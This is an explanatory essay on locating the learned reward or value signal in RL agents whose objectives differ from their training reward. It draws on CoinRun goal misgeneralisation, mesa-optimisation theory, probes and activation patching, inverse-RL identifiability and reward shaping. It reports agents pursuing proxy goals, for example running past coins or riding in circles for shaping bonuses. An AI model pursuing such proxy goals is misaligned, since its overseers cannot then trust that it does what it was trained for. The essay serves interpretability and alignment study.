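# Finding the internal reward or value signal of a network whose learned objective differs from its training objective

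## What a learned objective is and what one would look for inside the network

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network takes actions in an environment, code outside the network gives the results a score, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. A network that earns high reward throughout training may still have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, and may keep pursuing it when the two no longer occur together. To find out what such a network pursues, researchers can watch its behaviour or look inside it for the part that scores outcomes or actions.

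A standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and made their way competently to the right-hand end of the level. The training objective, meaning the reward or loss that training optimises, was to reach the coin, which was the only source of reward. The learned objective, meaning what the trained network pursues, was something closer to "go right". To find this objective inside the network, one would look for information that right is good, though it is possible that no part of the network holds it.

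### Reward, value and the critic

Reward belongs to a single step. In CoinRun it is 10 on the step that reaches the coin and 0 on every other. The return from a given moment is the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with a discount γ, a number slightly below 1, that shrinks a reward the further off it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state if the agent keeps behaving as it does. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. Reward depends on what has just happened, whereas value is a forecast. With γ = 0.9, if a player is three steps from the coin and certain to reach it, the state's value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, although the next step brings no reward. One step closer, the value is 9, and the next step still brings no reward. Inside a network, activations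 that climb steadily as the player nears the coin look like value, while those that jump only on arrival look like reward.

The temporal-difference error compares two successive forecasts. If a step brings reward r and leads from state s to state s′, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The error δ is zero when the step went as forecast. Suppose a half-trained forecaster outputs 5 at three steps from the coin and 9 at two steps. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1, so the step went better than forecast and 5 was too low.

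The CoinRun agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. In an actor-critic network, the actor outputs a probability for each possible action, and the critic head outputs one number, an estimate of V(s). During training, the agent plays for a while, and the training code records each observation, action, reward and value estimate. From these the code computes temporal-difference errors and combines them over several steps to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than the critic's estimate. It then adjusts the weights to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, and to move the critic's estimates towards the returns that followed. The process repeats with the new weights.

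The network never contains the reward function. If a coin is worth ten points in a game, that rule is in the game's code. The network receives pixels, and the reward affects it only through changes to its weights. Deleting the rule after training would not change how the network plays. This fact is central to *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which describes reward as a reinforcement schedule. Rewarding an agent for putting trash away strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising trash and moving towards it, but those computations need not concern reward. A later note on the essay limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without giving the agent a model of its environment.

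The critic head is the obvious place to look for "right is good", because scoring states is its job. But its training target is the return on the training reward, so it is at best a forecast of coins. Its output also goes to the training code and not to the actor. Cut the head off after training and the agent plays exactly as before. (Q-learning agents are different. They take the action with the highest estimated Q, so there the score does drive the choice.)

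The actor and critic are often less separate than this suggests, since they can share most of their layers. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and whose actor and critic outputs are both computed from the same final hidden state. With this kind of sharing, training the critic also changes layers that the actor depends on, and value-like information in those layers could influence the action without passing through the critic head. Whether it does has to be checked in each network. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so inferring the actor's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

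### Training objective, mesa-objective and behavioural objective

Much of the vocabulary for such mismatches comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. A training procedure is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks may, like the bottle cap, do no such search themselves. The paper calls a network that does run such a search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below" and by contrast with "meta".

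"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the training objective, the one the training procedure optimises. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimiser uses in its own search. The behavioural objective is the one that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, whatever happens inside the system. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's observed behaviour. A bottle cap has no mesa-objective because it does no search, but it has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense that it behaves like a bottle cap.

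Training connects the base objective to the mesa-objective only at one remove. Hubinger and colleagues write the connection as two nested maximisations, on the assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy for its own objective:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

A network with weights θ produces the policy π_θ that scores best on its mesa-objective, and training selects the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the quantity that training maximises. The training score depends on behaviour, so any objective that produces the same behaviour on the training levels gets the same score. For example, suppose a maze agent is trained only on mazes with red doors. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical reward until the agent meets a blue door.

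### Why a wrong goal need not mean an internal optimiser

The CoinRun agents show goal misgeneralisation, which is the competent pursuit of a goal other than the training reward once conditions differ from training. This is not enough evidence to conclude that they have a mesa-objective of going right. The pursuit must be competent because an agent that gets stuck in a corner on new levels has simply failed to generalise. Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by asking whether an agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents, each with its own reward function, than under a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a different test. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little tuning would get it to perform the task, while its behaviour fits some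 other goal. This definition explicitly does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

A CoinRun policy could consist of a few reflexes: press right by default, jump if there is an obstacle ahead, and hold back if an enemy is close. It would cross most levels and run past most coins. Its behavioural objective would be "move right", but no part of it would score being on the right as good, because it never compares being on the right with being anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and note that their experiments do not address whether their agents contain any.

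How likely is training to produce a search instead of a bundle of reflexes? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a fixed budget P of optimisation. It can spend f(x) of this on a network that performs an amount x of searching for itself each time it runs, and divide the rest among the N situations as ready-made rules. Each situation then benefits by

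(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If each added unit of search takes more of the budget to build than the last, the best x satisfies f′(x) = N. Training should add run-time search until one more unit takes N units of budget, the same amount needed to improve the rules for all N situations by one unit each. More varied environments therefore favor more search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on many questionable simplifications. If we accept it anyway, a network trained on CoinRun could plausibly rely on reflexes instead of search, because the levels differ in layout but nearly all reward the same behavior.

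In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues have since presented their Sokoban network as an actual example. The network has no built-in planner, but it constructs plans internally and selects among them using a learned score that differs harmlessly from the training reward.

### Four forms a learned objective could take

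If reflexes count, one has to look inside the network for something broader than a mesa-objective. Paul Colognese, an alignment researcher, defines an internal objective as the criterion an agent's internal action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. The mechanism may be a search, a set of heuristics or a combination of the two. In a chess engine, the criterion is the function that evaluates positions. In a thermostat, it is the constant that represents the desired temperature, so the criterion does not have to be something that assigns scores.

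This definition is broad. An agent also needs a map of the walls and its own position to choose an action, so being used in action selection is not enough to make something an objective. The definition also assumes that one can tell which part of the network selects the action, which is far from obvious in a network of fifteen similar layers. Still, it covers at least four arrangements that would look very different inside the CoinRun agent.

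The most convenient thing to find would be an explicit scoring function. The network would generate candidate actions or plans, compute a number for each and choose the one with the highest number. "Right is good" would then be a number that increases the further right a plan ends. That number might be a reward signal, which scores a single outcome or step, or a value signal, which estimates the total reward that follows from a state or action. An investigator would look for activations that differ between candidates, rank them in the same order as the agent's choices do, and change the agent's choice when altered.

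A network could instead use a target representation, in which some activations mark where or what the goal is without scoring anything. Fixed machinery later in the network then moves the agent towards whatever they mark. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found activations that track the location of a piece of cheese in a maze and help steer the agent towards it. One can look for a target representation by moving the object and noting which activations move with it. This does not reveal whether the object attracts the agent, since a network that fled from cheese would also need to know where it was. The later machinery determines whether the agent approaches or avoids the object. The method might also fail in CoinRun, where the right-hand side is in the same place in every level, because the target could be a constant built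 into the weights, with no activation that varies between levels.

The weights may also hold only a pointer, with the environment supplying the content. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that has inferred from its inputs what training rewards, and whose objective "points to" that knowledge without containing a separate copy. A simpler pointer would be "go wherever the partner goes". Shah and colleagues report an agent that behaves this way. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though past reward was among its inputs. They examined only behaviour, so the case illustrates the idea without establishing that the network contains a pointer. Because activations decoded in one environment may represent something else in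 the next, an investigator has to find the rule that determines their content, which requires varying the thing the pointer refers to.

Turner's view suggests that a network may have learned a collection of heuristics that different contexts trigger, with no overall score. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea as "shard theory", first as an account of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions that reinforcement has formed and that particular contexts activate. In a CoinRun agent, these might be tendencies to move towards open ground on the right, to jump, and perhaps, weakly, to move towards a nearby coin. A search for a single region that scores outcomes would then find nothing, or find one of these tendencies and miss the others. The investigator would have to sample many situations,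 find out what drives the action in each, and study cases where the tendencies conflict. Mini and colleagues saw signs of this in their maze network, which went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner where the cheese had been during training in others, depending partly on how far away the cheese was.

Heuristics alone may not be enough for more capable systems. An agent that makes long plans in unfamiliar circumstances seems to need some way of comparing outcomes, and the toy model above predicts more internal search as environments grow more varied. Such an agent therefore probably scores outcomes somewhere, but a single score need not govern all its behavior. One network could well combine a target representation, a rough score for competing plans, and reflexes for use at close range.

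### Probes, ablation and swapping

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as the position of the coin or the future return, from a network's recorded activations. Good predictions on fresh data show that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, concluded that earlier probes of the Sokoban network had put weight on activations only spuriously correlated with its plan.

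Interventions test whether a network uses an internal signal by changing, deleting or swapping activations or weights and observing the effect on its behaviour. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero, to their average, or to values from other inputs. If the behaviour collapses, the component probably mattered, though *The Hydra Effect* (2023) cautions that zeroing typically puts a network in a state outside the range that occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the component.

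Activation swapping is usually called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In the maze, one would save the candidate activations from a run with the cheese at the top left and insert them into a run with the cheese at the bottom right. If they encode the agent's target, the agent should head for the top left.

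A larger effect from a swap is not by itself stronger evidence. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined methods that learn which part of a language model's state to swap. Swapping the learned part often changed the output more than swapping the whole state, and most of the excess came from the objective used to train the swapping method.

Even a faithful swap of activations that sends the agent somewhere new shows only that those activations help determine where it goes. To show that they represent a score, an experimenter has to keep the locations fixed, raise or lower the supposed score of one option, and find that the agent's choice shifts to match. Researchers can most easily test whether a method can do this on a model with a planted objective, a goal they trained into it on purpose so that they know the right answer beforehand.

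## What behaviour and internal access can identify in principle

The simplest methods for finding a network's objective use only its behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an investigator tries to infer a reward function from what an agent does. Even if the investigator could watch the agent indefinitely and record every action correctly, many different reward functions would still fit everything it did.

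### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability concerns reward functions that no behaviour in any environment could distinguish. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best. Neither does adding 5 to each, at least in tasks that never end, but where episodes can end, a bonus for every step could give the agent a reason to prolong them. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Experimental unidentifiability concerns reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some situation, but not in those observed so far. On the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" were experimentally unidentifiable, and moving the coin distinguished them.

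Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent would behave this way if only x carried a reward, or if another square y, which lies on some of the shortest routes, also carried a smaller one. In one layout with different walls, the agent's route shows that y does carry a reward. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives an idea of how the two rewards compare.

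An investigator who can design environments freely can recover the reward of every state, up to scale and a constant. Amin and Singh first pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state, which reveals which of the two has the higher reward. Repeating this with the higher-reward state from each pair eventually finds the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

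The procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally, and for the same reward, in every environment the investigator devises. A trained network may not meet either assumption. A CoinRun agent might act incompetently in a world where walking left teleports the player, and a network made of context-dependent heuristics could follow different heuristics in different worlds. Varied test levels are still the natural remedy for experimental ambiguity, but they have to stay close enough to the training levels for the agent to remain competent.

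### Reward shaping and the four squares

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If a reward can instead depend on the move from one state to the next, a much larger ambiguity appears. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add to the reward any term of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are best. The function Φ, called the potential, can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 in a state that ends the episode. Engineers add such terms to guide a learner with extra rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

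The proof shows that the added terms cancel along a path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. By the end of the path only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Each state's value therefore changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), and each action value from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the difference between the values of two actions in the same state is unchanged.

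Other bonuses can change the best policy. In Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a cyclist loses 1 for every step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, riding in a circle for ever earns more reward than arriving. Klassen also quotes a real experiment in which an agent was rewarded for cycling towards its goal but not penalised for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling, potential-based terms are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

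A small example shows what shaping does to an internal value signal. An agent can step left or right along a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, and stepping left from square 0 leaves it in place. Entering square 3 brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to go right, and the values of squares 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. We now add the shaping term, with Φ equal to these values and Φ = 0 on square 3. For example, the step from 1 to 2 receives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the step from 1 back to 0 receives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171.

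| Move | Original reward | Original Q | Shaped reward | Shaped Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0.729 | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 0.729 | −0.171 | −0.171 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

After shaping, all three squares have value 0. Reaching the goal gives no reward, and every wrong move brings an immediate penalty. The best policy is still to go right, and the difference in value between going right and going left on each square is the same as before. But an agent with the original reward has to look ahead to see why right is better, while one with the shaped reward only has to avoid the next penalty.

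Doubling Φ changes the reward for entering square 3 to −1 and the values to −0.81, −0.9 and −1, so the values fall as the agent nears the goal. The agent still goes there, because delaying would give a lower return.

The same policy is therefore compatible with a value signal that climbs towards the goal, one that stays flat and one that falls. An investigator who looks for activations that climb as the agent approaches its goal might find none in a network that pursues the goal perfectly. A probe can lead to the opposite mistake. If it is trained to output 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on the three squares, it will succeed on any network whose activations clearly distinguish the squares, even one that computes only the flat signal, because the probe itself can learn to convert position into value.

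Watching some agents learn would not help identify their reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the potential Φ added to its initial Q-values. Both make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

New mazes would not necessarily help either. A shaping term leaves the best policies unchanged in any layout of walls, as long as the discount stays the same. Amin and Singh avoid this problem only because they attach each reward to a state. In the table, the shaped reward for arriving on square 0 is −0.171 from square 1 but −0.081 from square 0 itself, so no reward attached to squares alone could reproduce it. A trained network need not use the simpler kind of reward, even if that kind seems more plausible.

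### What action probabilities reveal

If an agent always goes right, we can infer that it values going right more than going left, but not how much more. The penalty for turning back could be 0.171 or 17. An agent that sometimes chooses the worse action reveals more about the size of the difference, provided it makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

The standard model of such an agent is called soft-optimal. It maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The bonus is τ times their entropy, where τ, the temperature, sets how much randomness the agent accepts. In a state s, it chooses probabilities π(a|s) that add up to 1 and maximise

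Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)],

with the sum running over the actions. At the maximum, the quantity in square brackets must be the same for every action. If it were higher for one action than for another, moving a little probability to the first would increase the total. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the whole sum then equals that common number. But the sum is also the value of the state, V(s), so Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s) = V(s), or

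log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ.

Here Q and V include the entropy bonuses still to come. The right-hand side is the action's advantage (its Q-value minus the state's value) divided by the temperature τ. V(s) cancels when we compare two actions in the same state. Suppose the agent on square 1 goes right with probability 0.85 and left with probability 0.15. The natural logarithm of 0.85/0.15 is about 1.73, so the Q-value of going right is higher by 1.73τ. If τ is 0.1, the gap is 0.17. If τ is unknown, the probabilities give only the relative sizes of such gaps.

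How much this leaves open is a matter of counting. Three squares with two actions each need six rewards. The policy supplies three independent numbers, since the probability of left follows from that of right. Three numbers remain free, one for each square, and they are the values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this in general. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v you like. Then exactly one reward function makes that policy soft-optimal with v as its value function:

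f(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. Behaviour gives no direct information about v. Setting v to zero everywhere makes each action's reward its own log-probability times τ, so the agent seems to care only about the present step. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such short-sightedness.

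Observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that it depends only on the state and action. The discount factor is hard to vary in a trained network, because any discounting is built into the weights. The discounting may also not be exponential. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that behaviour is then generally insufficient to determine even which policy would be best for the agent's reward.

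The theorem applies to any policy that gives every action some probability. An investigator can therefore use the identity to convert even a purely reflexive CoinRun agent's action probabilities into differences in Q, although nothing in that agent forecasts anything. The resulting Q is for whatever reward would make the observed policy soft-optimal, which is a version of the behavioural objective. It is the Q for the training reward only where training has produced a soft-optimal policy for that reward. When the coin lies behind the player and the network still puts most of its probability on "right", the converted Q is also highest for "right", whatever the game's code rewards.

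*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which reward functions remain possible given different kinds of data. The table gives the results for a single known environment and discount factor, with unlimited data.

| What the investigator knows | What remains open about the reward |
| --- | --- |
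| Which actions are best in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best, including the size of each penalty |
| All action probabilities of a soft-optimal agent, and its temperature | Shaping, and how the reward for an action divides among its possible results |
| The complete Q-function | Only how the reward for an action divides among its possible results |

The last row is the best argument for looking inside the network, because doing so could reveal different rewards in two agents that observation could never tell apart. If an investigator could read Q directly from the network, they could calculate the average reward of each action as Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. On square 1, the step left has an original Q of 0.729 and leads to a square worth 0.81, so its reward is 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0. With the shaped Q, the same calculation gives −0.171 − 0 = −0.171.

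Even this knowledge may not carry over to new conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the same action leads to different results in a new environment, a reward inferred from Q in the old one can take any value in the affected states. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on the resulting state. For example, no data from the four squares constrain the reward for jumping straight from square 0 to square 3, because that jump never happens there. And if the new environment contains largely new states, as when the coin moves to a place it never occupied in training, the inferred reward depends mostly on the inference method's built-in biases. A researcher who has the network can avoid this extrapolation by running it in the new situation and observing its activations.

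### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that the agent is optimal or makes mistakes according to a known rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They are concerned with people, who err systematically, but their formal argument applies to any policy. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p maps a reward function to behaviour, reflecting the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

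For the agent on the four squares, at least these pairs fit:

- A rational planner with a reward of 1 for reaching square 3.
- An anti-rational planner, which does as badly as it can by its own reward, with a reward of −1 for reaching square 3.
- A planner that goes right whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero.
- A greedy planner, which looks only at the next step, with a reward for each step to the right.

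Every reward function fits the observed policy, because some possible planner would produce that policy from it. Moving the maze's walls does not help, since some planner would also produce whatever the agent does in the new maze. This ambiguity is therefore worse than Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, which the right environments can remove.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Given the simplest pair that produces the policy, we can run its planner on its reward to get the policy, then wrap that policy in a planner that ignores its input to get the third pair in the list. In any reasonable programming language, these two steps add only a few symbols, so this uninformative pair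 is almost as simple as the simplest one. The greedy pair is just as easy to build. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible description of a human is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias, down to how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and critics have a good reply. If an agent works by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for its policy may do so too. The empty description would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer. This reply undermines the claim that simplicity favours the empty descriptions, but it does not give the true pair a large enough lead to rely on, and it does not address the sign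 flip.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a plausible goal. These are hard to write down for people. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a thesis on the same problem, says that it is practically impossible to fully capture the relation between human preferences and behaviour in a simple model. With a neural network, an observer can at least examine the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

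### Does opening the network help?

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong a similar question about people, which was whether a perfect model of the human brain would help without a further function that extracts the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it. In reply, Armstrong distinguished three levels of access. Black-box access shows what the agent does in any circumstances. White-box access adds the algorithm, with all its modules and the connections between them. Structured white-box access adds labels showing which module holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

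Complete white-box access to a network lets researchers record and change every number in it, but doesn't identify which parts hold beliefs, which hold preferences and which select actions. The diagram of connections is not enough to settle this. If two modules both receive observations and both feed into the one that selects actions, either could be labelled "beliefs" and the other "preferences", and the diagram would look the same. One could also expand the action selector to include nearly the whole network, which leaves only a single connection to label "preferences". This is another form of the planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong proposes placing further requirements on the labels, such as that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs as observations come in.

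A deeper objection is that a network's preferences may be a function of the whole system that only an observer ever computes, rather than something a particular module represents. For example, "this agent prefers the right-hand side" is a good summary of a CoinRun network made of reflexes. A researcher could calculate the strength of that tendency from the weights, but the network itself never computes or uses the result, so a search for the part that stores it would fail however good the tools were.

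The best reply is that a claim about mechanism implies what will happen if the network is edited, which a summary of behaviour does not. Suppose a network trained on the four squares appears to store a reward of 1 for square 3, and an investigator moves that 1 to square 0. If the network plans from the stored reward, the agent should turn round on squares 1 and 2 and walk left. If the network works like the planner that ignores rewards, the agent will carry on to the right. If it stores a separate reward for each correct step, editing one of them should turn the agent round on one square only. The three descriptions fit the same behaviour but predict different results from this kind of edit, so an investigator can rule some of them out by testing the network's causal structure.

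This test does not rule out the anti-rational planner, because a network that minimises a cost responds to every edit exactly as one that maximises the corresponding reward. From behaviour alone, an observer cannot tell a goal from its opposite. But once the investigator knows whether the later layers select actions with high or low values, the two descriptions differ only in the sign they give to the same activation, and the choice between them is a matter of notation.

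Shaping can make such experiments misleading. If an agent chooses by comparing the values of the squares it could move to, adding 1 to all of those values doesn't change its choice. An investigator who raised the whole signal and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. To test whether it does, the edit has to raise the value of one square relative to another.

Causal tests also do not answer the objection for some networks. If no edit produces the pattern expected from a stored goal, the investigator may have looked in the wrong place, or the network may have no stored goal. The tests can establish that a particular component functions as a preference, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that no component does.

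### Four criteria for a candidate signal

An investigator who finds an activation or direction that might be a trained network's reward or value signal must rule out other explanations that fit the same data. Four requirements exclude most of them.

A signal that represents the learned objective should follow the learned goal when that goal conflicts with the training reward. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the right end, so a forecast of coins and a measure of progress to the right rise together, and recordings from those levels can't separate them. When the coin is on the left, a signal that rises as the agent moves right is a candidate for the learned objective. A signal that rises near the coin is more likely to be left over from predicting the training reward, unless the agent has started going for coins.

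*The signal must lie upstream of action.* A critic head's output does not. For any other candidate, the investigator has to intervene on it and check that the action probabilities change, preferably in the direction and on the occasions predicted beforehand.

*Changing the signal changes what the agent pursues, not just how well it pursues it.* Damage to almost any important component will alter behaviour. If deleting a signal makes the CoinRun agent jump into walls, the signal may have encoded the positions of obstacles. The evidence is stronger if the agent still clears obstacles and avoids enemies but now heads somewhere else. A representation of the target can also meet this requirement, so calling the signal a reward or a value also requires showing that the agent's choices depend on the signal's size.

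*Confidence, perception and world knowledge do not explain the signal.* As an agent approaches its goal, the goal comes into view, the remaining distance shrinks and the correct action usually becomes more obvious. On the four squares, the gap between right and left grows from 0.081 to 0.171 to 0.19 towards the goal, so an agent whose randomness depends on these gaps becomes more certain of going right. This also happens under the shaped reward, where every square has the same value. A signal that rises towards the goal could therefore be a measure of certainty in a network with no graded value. Excluding this requires situations where the agent is equally certain, sees similar things and knows the same facts about the level, but one outcome is better than the other by the learned objective.

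## Behavioural tests and the comparison of actor with critic

Testing whether an internal signal follows the learned goal or the training reward requires situations in which the two conflict. The CoinRun study produced the first clear examples in deep reinforcement learning. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) described the agents' behaviour in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A later version, renamed *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added tests of the critic.

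The agents that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 generated levels. The team also trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. The larger this share, the less often the agents missed the coin and ran on to the end. At 2%, such failures were already about a third as common. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post about the work by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021). A small share of levels in which rival goals conflict can evidently change which goal an agent learns.

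An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the reward as a goal. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest brought reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Koch and colleagues tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of those it already carried.

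### What the critic scored highly

To see what raised the critic's output, Koch and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In the episode they plot, the critic's output peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. If the actor had been choosing moves that led to states the critic scored highly, it should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through.

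The critic would have been a misleading guide to the actor's goal, but a convincing one, because "get to the end wall" describes everything the agent does in an ordinary level. The actor and critic disagreed even though they were separate heads on one shared convolutional network, so sharing most of the layers does not guarantee that the two learn the same goal.

The critic's scores need not express a goal. In training, being next to the end wall was strong evidence that reward was about to arrive, so the critic may simply have learned to predict reward from the wall. The actor's behaviour is also ambiguous. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the agent never had a reason to stop or turn round there. Passing through the wall shows that the actor does not follow the critic's ranking of states, but we would expect this both from a network that scores being further right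 as better and from one that presses "right" by habit.

### Tracing the critic's output back to the image

Koch and colleagues also made attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to an output. They calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the critic's score. The direction of the effect was hard to interpret, because buzzsaws, which kill the player, sometimes seemed to raise the score. The team therefore used only the size of each effect. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though the team acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat.

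An earlier study had found a critic that did respond to coins. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the value output of a CoinRun network back to the third of its five convolutional layers. They reduced the layer's channels to a small number of directions and labelled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One direction detected coins. A curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall once activated it, and the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

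When jbkjr and Langosco ran this network on levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin, as their own agents had. The coin contributed positively to the value estimate on ordinary levels, but generally did not on the altered ones. They also searched for directions again using images from the altered levels. Several of the directions they found responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins in every context. Someone who studied only the ordinary levels would have found a coin detector contributing to a value estimate, and could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing coins.

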